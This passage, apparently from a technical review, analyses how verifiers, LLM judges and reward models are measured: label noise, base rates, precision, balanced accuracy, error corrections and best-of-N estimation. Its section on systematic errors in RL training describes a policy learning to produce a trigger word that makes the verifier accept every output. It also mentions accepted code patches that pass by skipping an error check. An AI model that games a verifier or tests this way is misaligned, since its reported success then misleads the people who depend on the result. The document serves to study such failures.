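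Tests from ordinary software projects accept more wrong outputs. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) studied code changes by three AI tools that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the project's developers edited when they fixed the issue. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the accepted changes failed. They then used a language model to write tests that compared the accepted changes with the developers' own, and 29.6% behaved differently. They inspected 77 of these by hand and judged 28.6% certainly wrong. Overall, they estimate that about 11% of accepted changes are wrong, which inflates the share of issues solved by about 6 percentage points. In one case, a program wrongly reported an error about imaginary coordinates, and the accepted change skipped the check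 that produced the error.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the opposite error in the same benchmark. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the task description didn't mention. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a working solution that uses another name fails.

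The two findings are compatible. Wang and colleagues examined only accepted changes, so they could find only wrong acceptances. OpenAI examined only tasks that a strong model often failed, which is where wrong rejections would be concentrated. The tasks OpenAI found to be flawed make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500, but it left 362 tasks unchecked.

Adding tests helps catch wrong programs but can also reject correct ones. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), extra machine-written tests for 257 problems cut the average share of wrong programs accepted from 8.27% to 2.11%, but on 134 of those problems they also rejected more correct programs. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) audited 2,821 programs that passed the original tests of MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, but failed a much larger set of generated tests. Only about 48% were actually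 wrong. An evaluator who assumed the larger set was always right might therefore overestimate the original tests' errors by a factor of about two.

Zhang also points out that test errors are persistent. The same wrong program passes the same weak tests every time, so drawing more samples for that problem doesn't average out the error.

### Verdicts from people and models

When a task has no answer key or tests, the label is often a person's preference between two outputs. Such a label is usually wrong in the sense that most competent judges would have chosen the other output, and the error can favor either one.

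Disagreement between annotators limits the score that even a perfect reward model can reach. Suppose two annotators err independently, each at rate $e$. They disagree when exactly one is wrong, which happens at rate $2e(1-e)$. If they agree on 75% of pairs, each is wrong about 15% of the time, and a perfect reward model would score only about 85% against either annotator's labels. A reward model that scored 90% would probably have learned that annotator's habits.

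In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured human agreement on a more objective task. Two groups of annotators judged whether an AI-written research report or the record of a coding agent's work met a specific written requirement. The groups agreed on 90.4% of 2,458 cases, with a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.81. By the formula above, each group was wrong about 5% of the time.

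Peng and colleagues then re-examined the disagreements to settle the final labels. Against those labels, the human groups averaged a balanced accuracy of 94.5% on research reports and 90.5% on coding, while the best models scored 94.7% and 89.4%. At that level of accuracy, labels from a single group would be too noisy to show whether a model was better than the annotators. The final labels are more accurate, but they still contain any mistakes that both groups made.

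Models are cheaper than human judges, but Gupta and Joshi conclude that models tend to err towards accepting answers. One language model, tested on 500 competition problems, accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. However, one trained reward model erred the other way, accepting only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejecting 39.2% of correct ones.

Some evaluators label an answer correct if most of a model's samples agree with it. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the majority answer was wrong on 26% of those 500 problems and on 73% of a harder set from the 2024 AIME, an American school competition. Using several different judges helps less than one might hope. In another study, nine leading models made such similar errors that together they were worth about two independent votes. The two models in Xu and colleagues' study did much better, but they had an answer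 key.

### What label errors do to a score

Suppose a verifier gives the right verdict with probability $a$, and each label is wrong with probability $e$, independently of the verifier. The verdict matches the label if both are right or both are wrong, so the measured accuracy is

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

With 10% label error, a verifier with a true accuracy of 95% scores 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86%, and one with a true accuracy of 90% scores 82%. A perfect verifier scores 90%. In general, a verifier with true accuracy $a$ scores $e + a(1-2e)$ when the label error rate is $e$, so random errors shrink every gap between verifiers by the same factor, here 0.8. They make differences harder to detect, but on average they don't change the ranking.

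Errors that the labeller shares with a verifier raise that verifier's measured accuracy, because each shared error counts as a success. If the verifier's true accuracy is $a$, the label error rate is $e$, and the verifier and the label are both wrong on a share $s$ of outputs, then the measured accuracy is $a - e + 2s$. In the table, the labels are again wrong 10% of the time.

| | True accuracy | Both wrong | Measured accuracy |
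|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier F, unrelated to the labeller | 95% | 0.5% | 86% |
| Verifier G, unrelated to the labeller | 90% | 1% | 82% |
| Verifier G, closely related to the labeller | 90% | 8% | 96% |

G appears to be 10 points better than F when it is really 5 points worse. A less close relationship would still mislead the evaluator, since G would appear equal to F if it shared only three in ten of the labeller's errors.

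This could easily happen when a model does the labelling. Malik and colleagues found that reward models favour outputs from the family they were built on, and related models may well share mistakes too. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, used GPT-5 to label a set of university-level proofs and then tested weaker models on them, including the related GPT-5-mini. If GPT-5-mini overlooks the same errors as GPT-5, its score is too high relative to those of unrelated models.

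### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

Even a perfect answer checker accepts a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty steps. This is a labelling error if someone will rely on the reasoning or train a model on it, but not if the developer needs only the final answer.

Uesato and colleagues had already counted such reasoning errors in 2022, and Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark, *PROCESSBENCH*, to test how well models find them. It has 3,400 solutions by twelve language models to problems from four collections. A process reward model or judge must identify the first wrong step or mark every step correct. Zheng and colleagues ask only for the first error because later steps may follow validly from a wrong number, so whether they are wrong is debatable. In one solution, the first two steps correctly reduce cos 568° to cos 208°. The third step wrongly equates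 cos θ with cos(180° − θ), which has the opposite sign, so the correct answer is the third step.

ProcessBench uses mistakes that models made naturally, whereas PRMBench uses manufactured ones. Three experts with doctoral-level mathematical training marked the mistakes in each solution, with reference solutions to help. If they disagreed, Zheng and colleagues added a fourth expert and then a fifth until three agreed. They discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three experts agreed. This removed many of the most debatable cases, so scores on the benchmark are probably higher than they would be on all solutions.

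For each collection, Zheng and colleagues took equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. The table shows how often the right answers relied on a faulty step and how often the first three experts agreed on the solutions that stayed in the benchmark.

| Problems | Right answers with a faulty step | First three agreed, faulty solutions | First three agreed, sound solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
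| GSM8K (grade school) | 3.5% | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (competition) | 18.8% | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 51.8% | 47.8% | 80.1% |

On the hardest problems, a correct final answer was no better than chance as evidence of sound reasoning. Experts also found these solutions the hardest to mark. Human step labels in other datasets may be even less reliable, since Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a widely used training set, are wrong.

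ProcessBench reports an F1 score, which here means the harmonic mean of the accuracy on faulty solutions, $p$, and the accuracy on sound ones, $q$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2pq}{p+q}$$

The harmonic mean of two accuracies is low if either one is low. One process reward model found the first error in only 4.0% of faulty Omni-MATH solutions but passed 95.0% of sound ones. The plain average of these accuracies is 49.5%, but their harmonic mean, the F1 score, is 7.7%.

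### Why best-of-N flatters models that score steps

Before ProcessBench, developers mostly tested process reward models by best-of-N, counting how often the selected solution had the right final answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, explain why this can reward poor judgement. Suppose one candidate reaches the right answer through a faulty step, and another reaches a wrong answer through a subtler mistake. A model that notices only the faulty step selects the second candidate and is scored as wrong, while a model that notices neither mistake may select the first and be scored as right.

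Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, trained process reward models on step labels from three sources. One source was trial completions. A language model continued a solution eight times from a given step, and the step counted as correct if any continuation reached the right answer. A faulty step can pass this test if the model recovers from it or makes a second mistake that cancels the first.

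| Source of training labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial completions | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1% |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5% |
| Human annotators (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5% |

The two tests rank the three models in opposite orders. The best-of-8 scores are within one point of each other, so their order could be due to chance, and all three are below the 66.2% achieved by taking the majority answer among the eight. The 16-point gap on ProcessBench is much more convincing. At the very least, best-of-8 did not reveal a large difference in the models' ability to find errors.

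The researchers then tested published models on the 521 ProcessBench solutions that had a right answer and a faulty step. Seven open models from other teams located the error in 10% to 28% of cases, averaged over the four collections. Qwen's new models located it in 54% and 58%. These figures count only errors located at the correct step, so some models may have detected an error more often. The averages also weight the four collections equally, although GSM8K supplied only seven of the solutions.

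Four of the open models gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. This suggests they were largely scoring the answer rather than the reasoning. Best-of-N is still a direct test for a developer who needs only right answers, but a good result is weak evidence that a model can check reasoning.

### False alarms that were real errors

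Expert labels can also make a strict verifier look worse than it is. Huang, Tang and colleagues had language models check each proof several times and rejected it if any check found an error. Their main version checks the whole proof, then each half, then smaller pieces. They tested it on human-graded, olympiad-level proofs and counted only those with full marks as correct.

With GPT-5-mini, the stricter method accepted 85.0% of the proofs labelled correct, compared with 91.7% for a single check. Its strictness seems to make it reject more correct proofs. The researchers then read some of these apparent mistaken rejections by hand.

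| Model | False alarms reviewed | Serious error in the proof | Minor error | Unfounded objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

For the three stronger models, about half or more of the reviewed false alarms pointed to serious errors that the graders had missed. If GPT-5-mini's 20 cases are typical, correcting the labels would raise its acceptance rate for correct proofs from 85% to as much as 92%. But nearly all of the small Qwen model's objections were unfounded, so an evaluator can't assume that a strict verifier is right whenever it disagrees with the experts.

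The samples are small, and the method's developers reviewed them. They also concentrated on the false alarms, so the review could only improve the verifier's apparent performance. Errors that both the graders and the verifier missed would have stayed hidden.

### Auditing the labels

An evaluator can avoid this bias by re-marking a random sample of the outputs where the verifier and the label agree, as well as a sample of those where they disagree. The people re-marking them should not see the original label or the verifier's verdict.

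Verifier B from the earlier example agreed with the labels on 3,480 of 4,000 outputs, or 87.0%. Suppose the evaluator re-marks 100 of the 520 disagreements and finds the label wrong in 40, then re-marks 200 of the 3,480 agreements and finds it wrong in 4. At these rates, B was right in about 208 of the disagreements, and B and the label were both wrong in about 70 of the agreements. B's estimated accuracy is therefore (3,480 + 208 − 70) / 4,000, or 90.5%, and about 7% of the labels are wrong. Re-marking only the disagreements would have given 92.2%. Label errors are rarer among the agreements, but there are so many agreements that even a 2% error rate changes the estimate noticeably, and the evaluator needs a fairly large sample to measure that rate.

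An evaluator who only wants to rank two verifiers can save effort by rechecking the labels only for outputs on which their verdicts differ. When the verdicts match, both verifiers are right or both are wrong, so a label error doesn't change the gap between their scores.

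## Allowing for the base rate of correct outputs

Even with perfect labels, a verifier's accuracy depends on how many of the test outputs are correct. Verifier A from the earlier example accepts 95% of correct outputs and 30% of incorrect ones, while verifier B accepts 80% and 10%. When 30% of the outputs were correct, B was more accurate, at 87% against A's 77.5%. If the generator improved until 80% of its outputs were correct, and both verifiers kept the same error rates, A would be more accurate, at 90% against B's 82%.

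Write $t$ for the true positive rate and $f$ for the false positive rate. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \pi t + (1-\pi)(1-f)$$

This comes to 0.70 + 0.25π for A and 0.90 − 0.10π for B, and the two are equal when π is about 0.57. Below that base rate, B is more accurate because it is better at rejecting incorrect outputs, which are then common. Above it, A is more accurate because it is better at accepting correct outputs.

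### Precision and Bayes' rule

A developer who uses only the accepted outputs may care more about *precision*, the share of accepted outputs that are correct. Of all outputs, a share $\pi t$ are correct and pass the verifier, and a share $(1-\pi)f$ are incorrect and pass it. Bayes' rule therefore gives

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

| Base rate | Precision of A | Precision of B |
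|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76.0% | 88.9% |
| 30% | 57.6% | 77.4% |
| 1% | 3.1% | 7.5% |

Suppose 10,000 attempts at a very hard problem include 100 correct ones. B accepts 80 of the correct attempts, but it also accepts 990 of the 9,900 incorrect ones, so only 80 of the 1,070 attempts it accepts are correct.

The same rule is easier to use with odds. The odds that an accepted output is correct are the odds before verification multiplied by $t/f$, which is 8 for B and about 3.2 for A. At a base rate of 1%, the starting odds are 1 to 99, so a verifier needs a $t/f$ of 99 to reach 50% precision. B would have to cut its false positive rate from 10% to about 0.8%.

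*When Does Verification Pay Off?* subtracts the generator's own accuracy from precision and calls the result *verifier gain*. It is the improvement a developer would get by drawing outputs until the verifier accepts one, with no limit on the number of draws. B's gain is 6.5 percentage points at a base rate of 1%, 47 points at 30% and 17 points at 80%. It is small at the low end because most accepted outputs are still wrong, and it shrinks at the high end because there are few errors left to remove. (Best-of-N accuracy also depends on the base rate, but by a different formula.)

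### Which measures change

*Recall* is another name for the true positive rate. The usual F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. *Youden's J* is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. William Youden proposed it in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. Balanced accuracy is (1 + J)/2.

| Measure | A at 30% | B at 30% | A at 80% | B at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77.5% | 87.0% | 90.0% | 82.0% |
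| Precision | 57.6% | 77.4% | 92.7% | 97.0% |
| Recall | 95.0% | 80.0% | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| F1 | 71.7% | 78.7% | 93.8% | 87.7% |
| Balanced accuracy | 82.5% | 85.0% | 82.5% | 85.0% |
| Youden's J | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Accuracy, precision, F1 and Cohen's kappa (the measure of agreement between annotators) change with the base rate, and the order of the two verifiers reverses on accuracy and F1. Recall, balanced accuracy, J and AUC stay the same.

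Another weakness of F1 is that it doesn't count correct rejections. At a base rate of 80%, a verifier that accepted every output would have an F1 of 88.9%, which is higher than B's. The F1 score in ProcessBench is a different measure and doesn't depend on the proportion of faulty solutions.

### The case for balanced accuracy

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that evaluators should choose language-model judges by balanced accuracy when comparing how often models do something, such as solving a task or breaking a safety rule. If a judge has the same error rates on two models, the measured difference between them is J times the true difference. Suppose a generator's true pass rate rises 10 points, from 30% to 40%. A's measured pass rate rises 6.5 points, from 49.5% to 56.0%, and B's rises 7 points, from 31% to 38%, so B preserves slightly more of the improvement.

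In one of their examples, 83 of 1,000 responses break a safety rule. Judge P catches 63 of them and raises 133 false alarms, while judge Q catches 47 and raises 69. Q is more accurate (90% versus 85%), largely because it wrongly flags fewer of the harmless responses, which make up most of the sample. P has the higher balanced accuracy (81% versus 75%).

Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy selected the judge that would rank five models best in 75.2% of cases, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. They drew each judge's two rates at random between 0 and 1, so about half of the simulated judges were worse than chance. Developers usually choose among judges that are much more similar, so the advantage of balanced accuracy might be larger or smaller in practice.

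J also doesn't account for sampling noise. In another of their examples, where the base rate is 20%, a judge with a true positive rate of 25% and a false positive rate of 2.5% (J = 0.225) ranks above a judge with rates of 20% and 0% (J = 0.20). But false positives make a measured rate noisier. By the standard formula for the variance of a proportion, the second judge would need about a quarter fewer responses to detect the same small difference between two models. It therefore seems to be the better judge for that purpose, despite its lower balanced accuracy.

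### When the two errors have different costs

Balanced accuracy gives the two error rates equal weight, which is wrong for many uses. At a base rate of 30%, switching from A to B prevents 140 wrong acceptances per 1,000 outputs and causes 45 more wrong rejections, so B is better unless a wrong rejection is more than about three times as harmful as a wrong acceptance. At 80%, the switch prevents 40 wrong acceptances and causes 120 more wrong rejections, so B is better only if a wrong acceptance is more than three times as harmful as a wrong rejection, even though B has the higher balanced accuracy at both base rates.

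Choosing a judge by balanced accuracy weights missed violations against false alarms in a ratio that depends on the test set. With 83 violations in 1,000 responses, one missed violation counts as much as 11 false alarms. Judge P catches 16 more violations than Q and raises 64 more false alarms, so P is the better choice if one missed violation is worse than four false alarms. A safety team might well accept four more false alarms for each additional violation caught, but it should make that decision itself. Collot and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend looking at the separate error rates too.

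*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared two systems on the same 495 claims. Each claim came with a document, and the systems had to judge whether the document supported the claim. Human annotators had marked 60% of the claims as supported. One system, Jev, is a commercial model that returns a verdict and a probability but no text. The other, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, cost 187 times as much per claim.

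| Measure | Jev | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.8% | 78.4% |
| F1, averaged over the two classes | 79.1% | 78.2% |
| Balanced accuracy, all claims pooled | 79.3% | 79.6% |
| Balanced accuracy, averaged over 11 datasets | 73.3% | 73.8% |
| Unsupported claims accepted | 23.2% | 14.1% |

Jev leads on the first two measures and Astra on the next two, although every number comes from the same set of verdicts. These leads are small enough to be chance. Pooling the claims raises both balanced accuracies by about six points, so the averaging method matters more than the choice of system.

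The last row shows a much clearer difference, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.5 to 13.6 points. Jev accepted 25 more supported claims than Astra and 18 more unsupported ones, so it is the better choice only if a wrong approval is less than about 1.4 times as harmful as a wrong refusal. Do Rosario and Atef expect wrong approvals to be more harmful than that, because a wrong refusal leads to a retry or a second check, whereas a wrong approval gives the user a false statement marked as verified. Jev's lead in accuracy also depends on the 60% base rate. With the same error rates, Astra would be more accurate if fewer than about 52% of the claims were supported.

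### Restating a score for another base rate

Many test sets contain equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs, which helps evaluators measure both error rates well. To restate a result for another base rate, a developer puts the two rates and the new value of π into the formulas above. On a balanced test set, B has an accuracy of 85% and a precision of 88.9%. If only 10% of outputs in actual use are correct, B's accuracy rises to 89% but its precision falls to 47%.

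Accuracy on its own is not enough for this calculation. A scores 82.5% on a balanced set, and so would a verifier that accepted 70% of correct outputs and 5% of incorrect ones. At a base rate of 10%, A's accuracy would be 72.5% and the other verifier's 92.5%. If a paper gives precision, recall and the base rate of its test set, a reader can recover the missing rate:

$$f = t \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}$$

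A benchmark's base rate of correct answers helps to interpret its results, even without an exact calculation. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested verifiers on 3,989 answers to science and mathematics questions, and 45% of the answers were correct. Specialised verifiers had the highest accuracy but tended to reject too many correct answers. That weakness would matter more for a developer whose generator is usually right.

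### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

Developers often report the share of a model's outputs that a judge accepts as if it were the share that are correct. A would accept 49.5% of the outputs in the earlier example and B would accept 31%, although only 30% are correct.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the algebra for language-model judges. The judge accepts a share $p = \pi t + (1-\pi)f$ of all outputs, which rearranges to

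$$\pi = \frac{p-f}{t-f}$$

For A this gives (0.495 − 0.30)/0.65, and for B it gives (0.31 − 0.10)/0.70. Both come to exactly 30%.

Whether a raw pass rate is too high or too low depends on the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a judge that accepts 90% of correct outputs and 30% of incorrect ones. Its raw pass rate is too high when the true rate is below 75% and too low when the true rate is above 75%. In general, the raw rate is right only when π equals $f/(f+1-t)$. For B that point is 33%, so its raw rate of 31% was nearly right only because its true rate happened to be close to 33%.

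The evaluator has to estimate $t$ and $f$ from human labels, and dividing by J magnifies any error in those estimates. Suppose people label 200 random outputs, 60 of them correct, and the evaluator then runs the judge on a very large number of others. By the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use, the corrected pass rate would have a margin of error of about 6.6 points with B and 8.6 points with A. Without a judge, the share of the 200 that people marked correct would have a margin of 6.4 points.

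Lee and colleagues found a similar result with real data. They tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, and none gave a more precise estimate than using the human labels directly. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, a judge based on GPT-4.1-mini did give a more precise estimate.

The correction is more attractive if a developer can label outputs once and reuse the estimated error rates for later generators. This works even if the base rate changes, as long as the error rates stay the same. Suppose a developer calibrates A on outputs that are 50% correct, where it accepts 62.5%, and then applies it to a generator that is right 80% of the time, where it accepts 82%. A has the same error rates on both generators, so the Rogan–Gladen formula gives the right answer, (0.82 − 0.30)/0.65, or 80%. The simplest form of prediction-powered inference would instead subtract the 12.5-point error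 found in calibration, giving 69.5%.

### What happens when the error rates change

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested that assumption on two models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level exam questions. On the biology questions, a judge based on Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3 12B, although Gemma 3 was more accurate by 4.8 points.

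| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3 (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | −11.5 | −16.5 to −6.3 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −21.8 | −34.1 to −11.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −6.6 | −64.1 to +34.6 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +13.7 | +4.2 to +22.4 |

The shared correction nearly doubled an estimate that already had the wrong sign. Estimating separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but made the interval too wide to use. Only PPI++, a refinement of prediction-powered inference that relies less on the judge when the judge is poor, gave the right sign, but it overstated the lead.

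Fiedler recommends comparing J across generators before sharing a correction between them, but a shared correction can mislead even when the J values are close. On the mathematics questions, the judge's J was 0.64 for one model and 0.67 for the other, a difference that could have been due to chance. Gemma 3 was actually 0.3 points more accurate than the other model, but raw pass rates put it 3.8 points behind, and the shared correction put it 5.7 points behind. A developer comparing two models of similar quality therefore needs labels for both.

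### Stronger generators and harder problems

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's answers to 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 reasoning questions. The judges did not see the correct answers. To separate the generator's strength from the difficulty of the problems, they measured error detection only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, using one wrong answer per problem from each generator.

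Wrong answers from stronger generators were much harder to catch. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B's false positive rate was 32% on answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% on answers from Qwen3-32B. The true positive rate rose only slightly with the generator's strength. The paper's case studies suggest that weak models' errors are easier to catch because these models often contradict themselves, whereas a strong model that makes an early mistake tends to carry it through consistently and produce a solution that looks sound.

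Label errors could explain part of the change, since a strong generator's apparent mistakes are more likely to be correct answers that the checker misread. But label errors alone could explain a fall from 68% to 17% only if about three quarters of Qwen3-32B's "wrong" answers were right. That is hard to believe, because the researchers rechecked rejected answers with other rule-based checkers and two language models.

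Verifiers accepted fewer correct answers on harder problems, but their ability to catch wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty. Gupta and Joshi, citing the published version of the study, report that verifiers rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. One likely cause is that a verifier often solves the problem itself and compares the answers. On a hard problem, its own answer is more likely to be wrong, which leads it to reject a correct one.

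Two reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before giving a verdict, showed the same two patterns. The one difference was that they also caught more wrong answers on easier problems.

A verifier's errors also depend on which model generated the answers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* found that better problem solvers wrongly accepted more answers from themselves and others in their family, but slightly fewer from other families. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B belong to related families, which may have added to the fall in error detection, although Zhou, Xu and colleagues saw a similar decline with nearly all their verifiers.

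If a verifier's error rates change between generators, its estimated precision can be wrong even after adjusting for the base rate. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct answers and 32% of incorrect answers from a weak generator that is right 40% of the time. Its precision is 66%. A developer who switches to a generator that is right 80% of the time, and assumes the error rates stay fixed, would expect a precision of 92%. If the false positive rate rises to 83%, the actual precision is 82%, two points above the 80% accuracy without a verifier.

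Medical researchers call a similar problem *spectrum bias*, which David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein described in 1978. A diagnostic test may look excellent in a study that compares patients with advanced disease to healthy volunteers. In a clinic, the test has to detect early disease and distinguish it from illnesses with similar symptoms, so both error rates can be higher. Correct answers to hard problems are like early disease because a verifier often fails to recognise them, and a strong generator's wrong answers are like the illnesses with similar symptoms. In both fields, the remedy is to measure error rates on the kind of cases the test or verifier will be used on.

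### J and the learning signal in training

The comparison with medicine doesn't hold in reinforcement learning, because the policy changes in response to the verifier's verdicts, including the wrong ones. If the verifier's errors are random, a correct output earns an average reward of $t$ and an incorrect one earns $f$. The policy learns from the difference, $t - f$, which is J, so J determines whether training helps.

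Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked this out for GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used training algorithm. GRPO samples several outputs for a prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, $\sigma$. The average advantage of a correct output over an incorrect one is therefore

$$\frac{J}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

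where $p$ is again the share of outputs that the verifier accepts. If J is positive, correct outputs become more common. If J is zero, training has no consistent direction, and if J is negative, incorrect outputs take over. Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors with a positive J slow learning down without changing where it ends, and their training runs with artificial errors showed the predicted change of direction at J = 0.

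J does not depend on the base rate, but the learning signal does, because $\sigma$ depends on how many outputs the verifier accepts. Suppose two verifiers each have a J of 0.7. The first rejects 30% of correct outputs, the second accepts 30% of incorrect outputs, and neither makes any other errors. When only 10% of the policy's outputs are correct, the formula gives 2.7 for the first verifier and 1.4 for the second. At a base rate of 90%, the two figures swap. Wrong acceptances therefore do more damage on hard problems, and wrong rejections do more on easy ones.

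The argument fails if the errors are systematic. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if it depends only on whether the output is correct, and systematic if it depends on other features of the prompt and output, such as a particular word. A policy can learn to produce the features that trigger systematic errors, which it can't do for random ones.

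Suppose a verifier is perfect except that it accepts every output containing a certain word, and that the word appears in 1% of outputs, whether correct or not. The false positive rate is 1% and J is 0.99, so the verifier looks almost ideal. But if the policy is right 30% of the time, outputs without the word receive an average reward of 0.3, while outputs with it always receive 1, so training makes the word more common. Once every output contains it, the verifier accepts everything and J is zero.

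The effect on true accuracy depends on what else the policy learns along with the word. A harmless opening phrase may only stop further improvement, but a habit that interferes with solving the problem can reduce accuracy. Egashira and colleagues saw training collapse even when the initial false positive rate was very low. Systematic false negatives are usually less harmful, since the policy can learn to avoid whatever causes the rejection, such as an unusual answer format, and still be rewarded for correct answers. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend reporting both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

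## Measuring accuracy when the best of N outputs is chosen

In best-of-N selection, a verifier's mistakes matter only if they lead it to choose a wrong output. To measure accuracy, an evaluator repeats the selection over many prompts and counts how often the chosen output is correct.

That figure means little without two reference lines. The lower one is π, the generator's own accuracy, which is also what a random choice among the N outputs would achieve. The upper one is the accuracy of a perfect verifier, which succeeds whenever at least one of the N outputs is correct:

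$$1-(1-\pi)^N$$

The probability that at least one of N outputs is correct is often called pass@N. If each output is independently correct with probability π = 0.3, pass@N is 51% for N = 2, 76% for N = 4 and 94% for N = 8. A verifier with a best-of-8 accuracy of 60% would therefore double the generator's accuracy but still fall 34 points short of a perfect verifier.

The formula for a perfect verifier's accuracy applies to one question at a time, so the evaluator has to compute it for each question and then average the results. Suppose a generator is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 10% of the time on the other half. At N = 4, a perfect verifier would get nearly 100% on the easy half and 34% on the hard half, or 67% overall. Applying the formula to the generator's average accuracy of 50% would give 94%.

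### Estimating accuracy from stored outputs

The evaluator can sample M outputs per question once, score and label them, and calculate how often the highest-scoring output is correct across all subsets of size N. This avoids the waste of sampling a new set of outputs for every value of N.

There is no need to list the subsets. Sort the outputs from lowest score to highest. The output in position $i$ wins a subset only if the other N − 1 members all come from the $i-1$ outputs below it, so its share of the wins is

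$$w_i = \frac{\binom{i-1}{N-1}}{\binom{M}{N}}$$

The estimated accuracy is the sum of these weights over the correct outputs. Here is an invented example with M = 4 and N = 2, which gives six possible pairs.

| Position | Score | Label | Pairs won | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | Incorrect | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Correct | 1 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | Incorrect | 2 | 2/6 |
| 4 | 0.9 | Correct | 3 | 3/6 |

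The estimate is 1/6 + 3/6, or 67%. The same counting gives 5/6, or 83%, for the upper line, which is the score of a perfect verifier, because only one of the six pairs contains no correct output. Putting π = 0.5 into the formula would give 75% instead. When an evaluator estimates π from a few outputs, the formula's result is too low on average, so counting subsets is better.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) credits this estimator to *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), an early project that used a reward model to choose among a language model's answers to long-form questions. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that the estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over repeated samples of M outputs. It also gives a form that avoids computing very large binomial coefficients.

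An unbiased estimate can still be very noisy. The top-scoring of the M stored outputs has a weight of N/M. With 64 stored outputs, that weight is 12.5% at N = 8, 50% at N = 32 and 100% at N = 64. When N equals M, there is only one subset, so each question scores either 0% or 100%, just as if the evaluator had run the selection once. Averaging over many questions reduces this noise, and storing several times as many outputs as the largest N reduces it further.

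*Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) simulated a related case with eight equally good candidates and a noisy judge. The mean squared error of its estimate was 0.045 at N = 4 and 0.182 at N = 8. The problem is worse when labels are scarce. In simulations with one labelled output per prompt, *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported a 95% interval about 5 points wide at N = 8 and 46 points wide at N = 256. Outputs that score high enough to win at N = 256 are rare, so few of the labels provide information about them.

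A judge that gives whole-number scores from 0 to 10 will produce many ties. Sorting software usually leaves tied outputs in their original order, so if the correct outputs came last in the file, they would rank highest in every tie. Shah and Li avoid this by averaging the weights within each tied group. If the top two outputs in the table had the same score, each would have a weight of 2.5/6, and the estimate would be 58%.

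### Why the winner's score is not a measure of quality

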